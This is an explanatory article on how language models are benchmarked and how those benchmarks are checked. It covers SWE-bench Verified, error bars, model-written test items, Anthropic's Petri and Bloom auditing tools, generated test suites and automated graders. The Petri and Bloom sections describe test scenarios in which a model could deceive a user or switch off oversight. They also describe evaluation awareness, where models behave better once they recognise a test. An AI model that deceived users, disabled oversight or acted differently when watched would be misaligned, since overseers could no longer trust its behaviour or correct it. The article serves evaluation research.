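# Automated testing of language models, and how to test the tests

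## How automated tests of language models work and why they are used

Developers, governments and buyers compare language models mainly with automated tests. Software gives a model a set of tasks, collects the answers and scores them, without a person reading every answer. The results appear in announcements of new models and on public leaderboards. They also inform safety decisions. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used a test of programming skill as one measure of how far its models can act on their own.

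A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a fixed way of running and scoring them, which lets evaluators compare models. Each task is an *item*, which includes whatever is needed for scoring, such as a reference answer. The *grader* is the software or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. A language model in this role is called an *LLM judge*. The *harness* is the software that gives a model the items, its tools and its limits, and collects the answers. Many newer benchmarks test *agents*, which are language models that act in several steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. A *transcript* is the full record of what a model wrote and did on an item. The *score* is usually the percentage of items that the grader marked correct.

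### An example: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems taken from SWE-bench, a larger set of 2,294 (the SWE-bench website lists both). Researchers built SWE-bench in 2023 from GitHub, the site where many programmers keep and discuss their code. Each problem began as an issue, meaning a user's report of a fault or request for a change, in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The project's maintainers later accepted a fix that came with unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and check what it returns.

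The model under test receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Working as an agent, it searches the files, edits them and submits the result. The harness then runs two groups of unit tests on the edited code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the "FAIL_TO_PASS" tests fail on the old code and pass on the maintainers' repaired code, so they check whether the model fixed the issue. The "PASS_TO_PASS" tests pass before and after the maintainers' fix, so they check whether the model's edits broke anything else. An item counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

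One item comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that a function stopped with an error on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The unit test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so any sound repair will pass. In an item from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user had complained that a function ignored one of its settings. A model could repair this fault and still fail, because the test requires a warning message in the exact wording that the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the model never received.

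Items of the second kind led OpenAI to screen the original set with the help of 93 software developers. Three of them independently read each of 1,699 items and rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how unfairly the tests treated valid solutions. OpenAI removed every item that received a 2 or 3 from any of its three raters, which eliminated 68.3% of the items, and drew the final 500 from the rest. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability, until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported faulty tests among the surviving items and signs that models had trained on the solutions.

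Test designers make as many decisions about the harness as about the items. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes its harness in *SWE-bench Verified*. It runs 484 of the 500 items because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. The prompt gives the model the issue, its tools, its budget of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) and an instruction not to modify the tests. The model then takes one action at a time and receives the output before taking the next. It has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes each project's history from after the issue because it contains the human fix.

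Such decisions change the score, sometimes by more than the choice of model does. Much of the effect comes from the *scaffold*, the part of the harness that provides an agent's tools and prompts and directs its steps. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the items in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-item subset of SWE-bench, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) measured 33% for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. To compare models alone, the maintainers of SWE-bench run them all in one minimal agent that has only a command line, but they warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of that agent are not necessarily comparable.

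### The case for automation

Automated testing moves human effort from grading answers to preparing test items. This saves work because evaluators can reuse the items, while every new model and every run produces more answers to grade. In 2024, for example, developers screened the items for SWE-bench Verified, which took about 5,100 readings. Since then, anyone has been able to test a new model on the benchmark without asking a person to grade its answers.

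Automated testing saves much of the labor of human grading. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than two dollars each. Their logs averaged about 115,000 tokens per run and totaled 2.5 billion, more than a team of human graders could read in any reasonable time. In most runs, a setting that made the model reason for longer lowered its accuracy, a pattern that a small study could have missed.

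Kapoor and Stroebl's harness ran agents in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Developers now release new models every few weeks, so an evaluation that takes a few months will describe models that many users have already stopped using.

Automated tests are also repeatable. The same unit tests, run in the same software environment, apply the same standard to a model from 2024 and one from 2026, whereas human graders get tired, disagree with each other and leave their jobs. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, names scale and consistency as the two advantages of automated grading. The consistency is limited, however, because a model's answers vary from run to run even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly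 due to how providers batch requests on their servers. Changes to the harness can also affect scores. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, software environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and it had to run key models again.

Some behaviour is too rare to find without automation. If an agent deletes a user's files in one run in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each transcript would need 500 hours to read them all. Automation also helps find rare successes. OpenAI ran its model o3 on items of SWE-bench Verified 64 times each to identify the ones it did not solve consistently. Repeated runs help distinguish tasks that a model cannot do from tasks that it can do but rarely does, which a single run cannot show.

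### What automation gives up

A unit test checks only what its writer thought to check. It does not measure whether the code is readable or whether a maintainer would accept it. Brand and Denain point out that a change can pass all of an item's tests and still introduce a fault that none of them covers, so the score can be too high as well as too low.

Automated grading also has a less visible effect on what a benchmark includes. The International Network warns that automation favours abilities that a machine can easily score over the ones that evaluators care about. For example, SWE-bench could use only fixes that came with new or changed tests, and Brand and Denain observe that this filter favours small, isolated faults. The human screening then removed loosely worded issues, which programmers normally have to deal with. These filters made the grading fairer, but they also made the benchmark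 less representative of a programmer's work. The International Network advises evaluators to justify the decision to grade automatically, and to check automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample of answers.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an average score can hide how reliable an agent is. An agent that scores 70% may fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, in which case its user can give those tasks to someone else, or on a different 30% in each run, in which case the user can't rely on it for any task. The score also counts an answer in the wrong format and a deleted database as one failure each. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models with five runs per task. Their preliminary findings are that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability (an aggregate of consistency,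 robustness and the ability to predict one's own failures) improved only marginally. They propose repeating runs, rewording prompts and deliberately breaking tools. Software can do all of this, so the weakness comes more from reporting one average from one run than from automation itself.

### The steps of an evaluation

The Princeton comment responded to a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for the US government. The draft, AI 800-2, is the most official account so far of how to run an automated benchmark evaluation. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and the International Network's July guide still links to the draft.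 In August, NIST (2026) opened comments on a separate draft evaluation framework, AI 200-2.

AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems. It focuses on the capabilities of language models and agents, though many of its practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot serve every evaluation purpose, and recommends them particularly when time, expertise or money is short.

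NIST divides automated testing into three stages. First, evaluators write down what they want to find out, then choose a benchmark suited to that goal. Second, they design a protocol (which items, prompts, tools and limits to use, and how many attempts to allow per item), run the evaluation, track the results and look for bugs. Third, they analyze the results statistically, publish the details and data, and make only claims that the evaluation supports.

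The International Network's guide follows the same order through the second stage and adds practical detail. It advises evaluators to keep complete logs and to start with small runs on a few items, because a wrong setting can spoil thousands of answers without showing in the average score. If they adjust the prompt to bring out a model's best performance, they should do so on one portion of the items, typically 70 to 80%, and report the score only on the rest, because a score on the items used for tuning partly measures the tuning.

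### From a claim to a score

A score on SWE-bench Verified measures a model's performance on a few hundred items, but people use it to support broader claims, for instance that the model can take over part of a programmer's work. Such a claim depends on an ability, such as fixing bugs in a large codebase from a written description. The items are meant to represent that ability, and the grader turns the model's answers into a score. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the score reflects the ability it is said to measure, and it can fail at any of these steps.

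The items may cover only a small part of the ability being tested. Brand and Denain found that experienced engineers could finish around 90% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in under an hour, according to estimates by the developers who screened the tasks. Nearly half of the items come from a single project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain think a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small to medium issues in Python projects. Software engineering is much broader and includes designing systems and working out what a vague request means.

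The score may also depend on something other than the ability being tested. In Brand and Denain's runs, some models often could not call the tools that the scaffold provided, and each such run counted as a failed repair. Other faults raise the model's score. NIST stresses that tasks and scoring functions have to capture what the evaluator intended, since a model that passes in an unintended way gets the same credit as one that does the work.

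A claim based on a test may also be broader than the ability the test measures. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, is a fair measure of performance at that level. Writers who cite it as evidence of general logical reasoning need a further argument, because its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Psychologists have dealt with this problem since the 1950s, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their classic checks to language models. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (*convergent validity*). Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate less with scores on benchmarks of unrelated abilities (*discriminant validity*). If all benchmarks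 correlate equally with one another, the mathematics scores may reflect only the general tendency of newer and larger models to do better at everything.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of how benchmark makers handle these matters. It began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers then answered the same questions about what ability each article's authors wanted to measure, what tasks and scoring they chose, and what they claimed.

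Of the articles, 78.2% defined the ability being tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. People disagree, for example, on what "harmlessness" covers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used invented ones at least in part. Data chosen because they were easy to obtain made up all of 12.3% of the benchmarks and part of another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them does not predict how well it will handle large numbers.

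For scoring, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching against a reference answer at least in part, and 17.1% used an LLM judge. Nearly every article had at least one weakness. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These counts are somewhat uncertain. One reviewer coded most of the articles alone, and on the 46 that two reviewers read, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, the figures for evidence and statistics fall too far short of good practice for coding errors of this size to account for the gap. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified, so it is unclear whether those do better or worse.

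### How exact a score is

The missing statistics are the easiest of these faults to repair. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of similar items that somebody could have written. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score that the model would get on the whole population. If each item is simply right or wrong, a proportion *p* of the answers is correct and there are *n* independent items, then

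standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

For a model that solves 80% of 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the result is compatible with a true rate from 76.5% to 83.5%.

If a second model scores 82%, its standard error is 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference between the two separate scores is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the 2-point lead runs from roughly −3 to +7. Two equally good models could easily differ by this much because of the choice of items alone.

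When both models have answered the same items, evaluators can measure the difference more precisely by comparing results item by item. The same items tend to be hard for both models, so the variation they share cancels out. Miller's formula for this *paired* comparison subtracts a term that grows with the correlation between the two sets of results. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.5 points to about 1.8, but the 2-point lead is still not statistically significant. By the paired formula, a lead of 2 points, or ten items out of 500, passes the usual 5% threshold only if the two models disagree on no more than about 26 items, for example if the better one alone solves 18 and the other alone solves 8. Readers cannot check how often the models disagree if a leaderboard shows only averages.

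Adding items to a benchmark helps it detect smaller gaps between models, but only slowly. Miller calculates that, on plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 970 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. By the same formula, a gap of 2 points requires nearly 2,200 items, and the smallest gap that 500 items can reliably detect is a little over 4 points. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6 points in the six months before February 2026, so the steps between successive leading models were mostly too small for the benchmark to confirm individually.

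Running each item several times reduces the error that comes from a model's own inconsistency. In Miller's example, two attempts per item cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of items remains. In a statistics publication announced in its *New Report* in February 2026, NIST distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of items from accuracy on the wider universe of similar items. Enough repeated runs can establish that one model beats another on these 500 issues, but most readers want to know whether it would also win on the next 500, and the error in that prediction includes the variation from the choice of items.

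The standard error of 1.8 points is optimistic for SWE-bench Verified because the formula assumes independent items, and items that share a source often pass or fail together. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified are unlikely to be fully independent, since nearly half come from Django. An evaluator who follows the International Network's advice and reports only on the 20 to 30% of items kept aside from tuning has 100 to 150 left, which gives a standard error between 3.3 and 4 points at a score of 80%.

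## Writing test items with language models

Telling similar models apart takes many test items, which people are slow to write well. Language models can write questions, simulated conversations and software tests in minutes, but some are faulty, so most of the work is checking them.

Perez and colleagues helped establish the approach with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They used language models to write 154 sets of questions, many about a model's opinions and preferences, and the workers they hired agreed with 90 to 100% of the answer labels. AutoBencher (2024), by Li and colleagues, treated item writing as a search for questions that are difficult and spread out different models' scores. In *ARENABENCHER* (2025), Liu, Dineen and colleagues used AutoBencher's measures of difficulty and spread but started from an existing benchmark. Their software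 rewrites every item because models may have memorised the old ones from their training data.

### From a specification to a finished item

The first step is to specify what the items should test and how many to write on each topic. In ArenaBencher, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each old item and describes the ability it requires, such as multi-step arithmetic. Each new item must test the same ability as the one it replaces, so the mix of topics stays the same.

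Without an old benchmark to copy, evaluators have to set quotas themselves, or the writing model's tendencies will determine the mix of questions. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had several models write political questions for *Bloom*, a report on a tool from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5's were largely neutral. Evaluators can find such a slant by classifying the whole set and counting, but a reader who looks at one question at a time will miss it.

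Next, GPT-4o writes five candidate questions, with answers, for each old item. The three best become examples in the next prompt, and the cycle runs three times. Typical faults at this stage are missing information and a change in the ability tested. Liu and colleagues show both faults in a word problem about distances. The original required multiplication and subtraction. The new version added a division and left out a time limit, which made it impossible to solve.

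A validity filter should catch such items. In ArenaBencher, an LLM judge checks whether the answer is correct and whether the question still tests the intended ability, yet the impossible word problem passed. Liu and colleagues call the judge independent, but it was GPT-4o, the same model that wrote the items, and a model that misses a missing fact while writing may miss it again while checking. Evaluators can look for these errors by having a different model solve each item without seeing the reference answer, then reading the items where its answer differs from the reference.

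Then the evaluator removes duplicates, because a model that writes hundreds of items tends to repeat itself. ArenaBencher has no separate step for this, since each new item replaces a different old one. Bloom instead has a diversity setting. At 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct ones with four variations each. If all five versions of a scenario always produced the same result, the 50 items would carry only as much information as ten, and the true standard error would be √5, or about 2.2, times what the simple formula gives. Near-duplicates make a score look more precise than it is, and evaluators can recognize them as groups of items that models pass or fail together.

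The fifth step tests the remaining candidates on a panel of models. ArenaBencher's pool had six small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In each round, the software picks three of them and keeps the candidates on which they do worst on average. Liu and colleagues define difficulty as 100% minus the best model's accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the best accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.6%, so difficulty rose from 9.9% to 41.4%.

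A harder benchmark does not necessarily separate models better. Liu and colleagues measure *separability* as the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of all the models. They claim in their abstract that it improved, but with the default settings it fell on all three benchmarks they rewrote, for example from 15.2 to 12.2 on GSM8K. This is to be expected, because the selection rule favours questions that every sampled model fails, and those questions don't distinguish the models. The paper also reports *fairness*, which is high when all models fail about equally often. By the paper's formulas, fairness equals 100 minus separability, so no rewrite can improve both.

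Testing items on a panel of models can also partly reverse the effect of the validity filter. Every model fails an impossible question, so it looks like an excellent hard item, and the software will select it over a sound one. A person should therefore start by reading the items that every model fails.

Another problem is that Liu and colleagues tested the new benchmarks on the six models that had helped to select the items. A model outside this group would have an advantage, because the items were not chosen for its weaknesses. The selection may also have changed the ranking within the group. A Mistral model that had trailed a Llama model by 26 points on the original GSM8K finished one point ahead on the new version. The Llama model may have memorised some of the old items, or the selection may have hurt it more than the Mistral model, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these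 explanations.

Finally, people check a sample. Three annotators with expertise in mathematics examined 100 of the new GSM8K items and judged that 95 still tested the original ability and 96 were correct and solvable. With a sample this size, the true share of faulty items could be between about 1% and 10%. This matters little while the best model scores 58.6%, but once the leading models score above 90%, a few faulty items per hundred can determine their ranking.

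### Conversations that probe behaviour

Some properties of a model appear only in a longer exchange. To test whether a model will deceive a user or disable the software that monitors it, evaluators need a situation that gives it the opportunity. Building one by hand means writing documents, simulated tools and the user's part.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that automates most of this work. A person writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario. In one, the model under test reviews a patient's case for a hospital. The files include a memo revealing that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments, and the model has access to a setting that turns off the administrators' oversight. A second language model, the *auditor*, plays an administrator and makes up the tools and their outputs. It can also return to an earlier point in the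 conversation and try another approach. An LLM judge then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. The first release came with 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic ran on 14 models.

The seeds come from people because models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Models were better at varying a scenario that a person had already worked out.

Bloom also invents scenarios automatically, but for one behaviour at a time. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. A model works out what would count as an instance, writes the scenarios, and simulates the user and the tools. A judge then rates each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Petri suits a broad search for unexpected behaviour, and Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs.

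Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom's judge against 40 transcripts that they had scored by hand. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With a sample of 40, the uncertainty range for that correlation is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. In its announcement of the tool, Anthropic reported lower correlations for GPT-5 (0.47) and o4-mini (0.27). Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which the team had refined by correcting Claude models' mistakes. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three to four transcripts each, so the result does not establish that the judge is accurate on any particular behaviour.

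In another check, Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to show ten quirks, such as flattering the user, and hid these instructions from the auditor and the judge. Bloom scored the altered model clearly higher than the ordinary one on nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and when the team read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong tendency, but a tendency that a model picked up in training may be harder to bring out than one it was instructed to show.

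The choice of auditor also affects the results. One quirk was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point on the ten-point scale, compared with about six for other auditors. An elicitation rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the models and settings that produced it, which Gupta and colleagues ask users to report.

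Anthropic published how closely different judges agree when scoring Petri transcripts, but no comparison with human scores. It advises users to calibrate the judge on a small set of transcripts they have reviewed themselves.

Generated conversations can also look artificial. Anthropic found that Petri's simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often as users in real chats, used "genuine" 183 times as often, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Such signs can help a model recognize that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and it may then behave better than it otherwise would.

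Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two ways to make test scenarios more realistic. The team rewrote the seeds to include more concrete detail, and it added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision before the tested model receives them. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%. This figure does not include cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it. However, the more realistic scenarios placed the temptation later and among ordinary material, and some models never noticed it. A model that misses the temptation gets the same good score as one that resists it, so evaluators have to check in the transcripts that the temptation came up at all.

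Anthropic describes Dish, an add-on to the third version of Petri that runs the tested model with the system prompt and scaffold of a real product. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends Dish for realistic assessments of deployed coding agents and plain Petri for broad comparisons between models. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over Petri's development in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hopes that developing Petri outside any AI company will make its results more credible.

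### Tests for software

Weak tests let bad programs pass a coding benchmark. Two measures describe how thorough a set of tests, or *test suite*, is. *Line coverage* is the percentage of a program's executable lines that run at least once during the tests. The *mutation score* is the percentage of deliberately broken versions of the program, called *mutants*, that the suite rejects, meaning that at least one test fails. A suite that rejects 110 of 200 mutants has a mutation score of 55%.

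High coverage does not imply a high mutation score. Suppose a function takes 10% off a price, and its only test checks that calling it does not cause a crash. Every line runs, so coverage is 100%. But the test also passes on a mutant that adds 10%, because it doesn't check the result.

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used a model to write test suites for 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. The benchmark gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, without the source code, and asks it to rebuild the program. The agent that wrote the tests for grading these rebuilt programs ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could read the source code and the existing tests, run the program, and measure line coverage as it went, adding tests for code that had not yet run. The suites contain 248,853 tests.

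Yang and colleagues also used software to flag weak checks, such as those that look only at whether the program exited normally, and had the agent revise them. This reduced the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. The team then deleted any remaining tests that the dummy passed or that the original program did not pass consistently.

On a sample of 100 programs, the generated suites had an average line coverage of 79.7%, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own suites. The advantage disappeared among the twelve projects whose own suites, like the generated ones, test the program's behaviour as a whole. For those projects, the generated suites averaged 62.2% and the developers' suites 66.1%. Coverage is also the measure on which the generated suites should do best, since the agent was working to increase it.

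*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used the mutation score and found much weaker results. The benchmark keeps 165 of the ProgramBench applications and gives agents only a written specification of each program, typically about 5,600 words long. The applications have an average of 74 mutants each, and each mutant violates one requirement. Tests that fail on the correct program do not count, because otherwise a suite could reject every mutant by rejecting every program.

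The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, rejected 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra reached 50.1%, and the other four models stayed below 40%. Few of the leading agents' tests were wrong, with 96.1% of Claude Opus 5's tests passing on the correct program. The suites missed mutants mostly because they left some behavior untested. For example, one specification requires a search command to accept several files, and in one mutant the command ignores the second file. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed it. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites contained only about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites. Combining the suites of three models raised the share of rejected mutants only to 59%, so the models tend to miss the same faults.

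These results do not contradict ProgramBench's, because the two studies gave the test writer different information and measured different things. ProgramBench's agent had the source code and a running count of the lines it had not reached, while TestSuiteBench's agents had to work out from a description what could go wrong. A suite can also run 80% of a program's lines and still miss many faults in them.

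One experiment suggests that the choice of measure matters more than the information the model receives. Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the working program as well as the specification. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The experiment covered one model, which had neither the source code nor a coverage tool, so the question remains partly open.

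ProgramBench's own suites, which TestSuiteBench uses as its reference suites, reject all of the mutants only because Egashira and colleagues built the mutants around them and dropped any that the intended test did not reject. The result therefore doesn't show that the suites are strong. This method can also produce unfair mutants. Unless told not to, the agent that made the mutants sometimes copied values from the reference test. One such mutant failed only when a user entered three particular domain names, which no other test writer could have guessed. The team instructed the agent to break the program's general logic instead, and removed unfair mutants in an audit.

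A mutation score depends heavily on the mutants. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) had models write tests for 100 small pieces of Python code that the models could read. The study made its mutants with simple mechanical edits, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another. Among the suites that ran properly, the average mutation score was between 90.2% and 96.2%, depending on the model and its settings. Line coverage was close to 100% for all of them, so it could not distinguish better suites from worse ones.

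The specifications in TestSuiteBench are also unusually complete. For 30 applications, Egashira and colleagues replaced them with the developers' own documentation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. An agent that has to rely on ordinary documentation may score far below the benchmark's main results.

### Can a model write items harder than it can solve?

A common objection to benchmarks written by language models is that a model cannot write a question it could not answer. If so, a benchmark would stop being useful once the tested models were as capable as the model that wrote it.

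The objection is sound when the model writing a question has to supply the answer from its own knowledge. If it cannot solve the problem, its reference answer will often be wrong, and it cannot reliably check other answers. ArenaBencher succeeded in using GPT-4o to write and check questions for much smaller models. This does not refute the objection, because the method might not work on models as strong as GPT-4o.

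Some tasks are much easier to write and check than to solve. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but finding them from the product can take impractically long. A writer who starts with the primes therefore has a hard question with a known answer. Similarly, a model can insert a bug into a working program for another model to find. But such tasks cover a limited range of abilities. Factoring large numbers, for instance, tests computing power more than mathematical understanding.

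The writer can also have information that the tested model lacks. In AutoBencher, the writer based factual questions on reference texts such as Wikipedia articles, while the tested models had to answer from memory. In TestSuiteBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was both a writer and a test subject. It built the mutants with access to the source code and the reference tests, but when it had just the specification, it wrote tests that rejected only 37.7% of the mutants.

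ProgramBench gives similar evidence. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on rebuilding programs, and none of them passed all the tests for even one program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests, and the nine models included Claude Opus 4.7, which is later and stronger. Sonnet 4.5 didn't have to rebuild the programs to write the tests. It ran each original program on many inputs and recorded the outputs, so the correct answers came from the program and not from the model's knowledge.

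Part of this difficulty comes from the scoring rule. A typical program has 770 tests, and a model has to pass them all. A model with a 99.9% chance of passing each test independently would still fail more than half of such programs. Many easy items can thus make a hard task, although the result then measures thoroughness as much as skill.

In test conversations, the auditor has no problem to solve, but it is limited by how well it can invent believable responses from every tool the tested model uses. Anthropic warns that auditors may fail to simulate complex software or large calculations. As tested models do more technical work, they may therefore notice errors that the auditor cannot avoid.

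A model that can solve a task may still be bad at testing it. Given the TestSuiteBench specifications, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that passed 92.7% of the reference tests, but its own tests rejected only half of the mutants. Evaluators therefore cannot choose a model to write tests by how well it solves problems. BenchBench, covered in a later section, directly compares how well models write tests. When a question has no easy check and no source to draw on, such as a difficult judgement in law or medicine, the model is still limited by its own knowledge, and an expert has to supply or confirm the answer.

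## Scoring answers without people

A reference answer is useful only if the grader can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Key Problem" of testing language models. A model can express one idea in many ways, and the best tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Evaluators can restrict the answers so that a fixed rule can check them, have a model grade them, or pay people to grade them.

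Fixed rules are preferable where the task allows them, because they score the same answer the same way every time and anyone can inspect them. The automatic graders, in rough order of preference, are exact match, a numeric or symbolic check, program tests, a comparison of end states, and an LLM judge. All of them accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

### Graders that follow fixed rules

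*Exact match* compares the answer with the reference character by character, often after standardizing capitalization and spacing. It rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "1 h 3 min" when the reference is "63 minutes". Some graders avoid this by searching for the reference anywhere in the response, but they then accept a response that lists several answers, even if only one of them is correct. Multiple-choice questions remove the problem of wording, but a model that guesses among four options will get about 25% right.

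The format of a multiple-choice test also affects the result. Biderman and colleagues ran five models on ARC, a set of school science questions, in two common formats. One compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer, and the other lists the options and has the model choose a letter. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the first format and 72.4% in the second, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, so the gap between them grew from about 12 points to 46.

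*Numeric and symbolic checks* compare values instead of characters. A numeric check can accept 0.333 for 1/3, and computer algebra software can confirm that 1/√2 equals √2/2. A numeric check with a generous tolerance also accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one. A symbolic check can accept (*x* + 1)² from a model that was asked to expand (*x* + 1)², because the two expressions are equivalent even though the model hasn't expanded anything. Both checks reject correct answers that the software cannot read, for instance because the model put words or units inside a formula.

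*Program tests* run the submitted code. As SWE-bench Verified showed, they reject valid code when a test requires a detail missing from the task description, and they accept faulty code when no test covers the fault. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a review of ten benchmarks, examined how often faulty code is accepted by adding tests, which changed the leaderboard positions of 41% of the agents on SWE-bench Lite and 24% on SWE-bench Verified. Another benchmark in the review, KernelBench, has models write code for graphics processors and checks it on random numbers, which can miss faults in how the code handles memory or inputs of different shapes.

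*End-state comparison* checks the final state an agent produces, such as the records in an airline's database, against the correct one. It suits agents because many sequences of actions can lead to the same correct result. But if the airline's rules forbid what a customer wants, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes even if it didn't understand the rules. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that combines this method with a search for expected text, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

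The comparison wrongly rejects good work when its description of the correct state is out of date. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, failed agents that had done the task properly because it checked for a page element that the website had since removed. The review estimates that outdated websites lowered agents' measured performance by 28 percentage points.

### LLM judges

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no answer that a fixed rule can check. For these, evaluators mostly use an LLM judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described the main forms. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *single-answer grading*, it scores one answer. Pairwise comparison is better at detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number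 of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but the scores may shift if evaluators replace the judge.

LLM judges accept wrong answers that look right, reject correct ones that look wrong, and sometimes miss plain errors. On WebArena, a benchmark of web browsing, an agent asked to find how long a route takes answered "45 + 8 minutes". The judge accepted this, although the correct answer was 63 minutes. A numeric check would have caught the mistake.

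Random errors do little harm to a ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) simulated a judge for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The judge used the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Errors that favour some models over others are more damaging, and research on LLM judges has focused on three sources of them.

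### Position, length and self-preference

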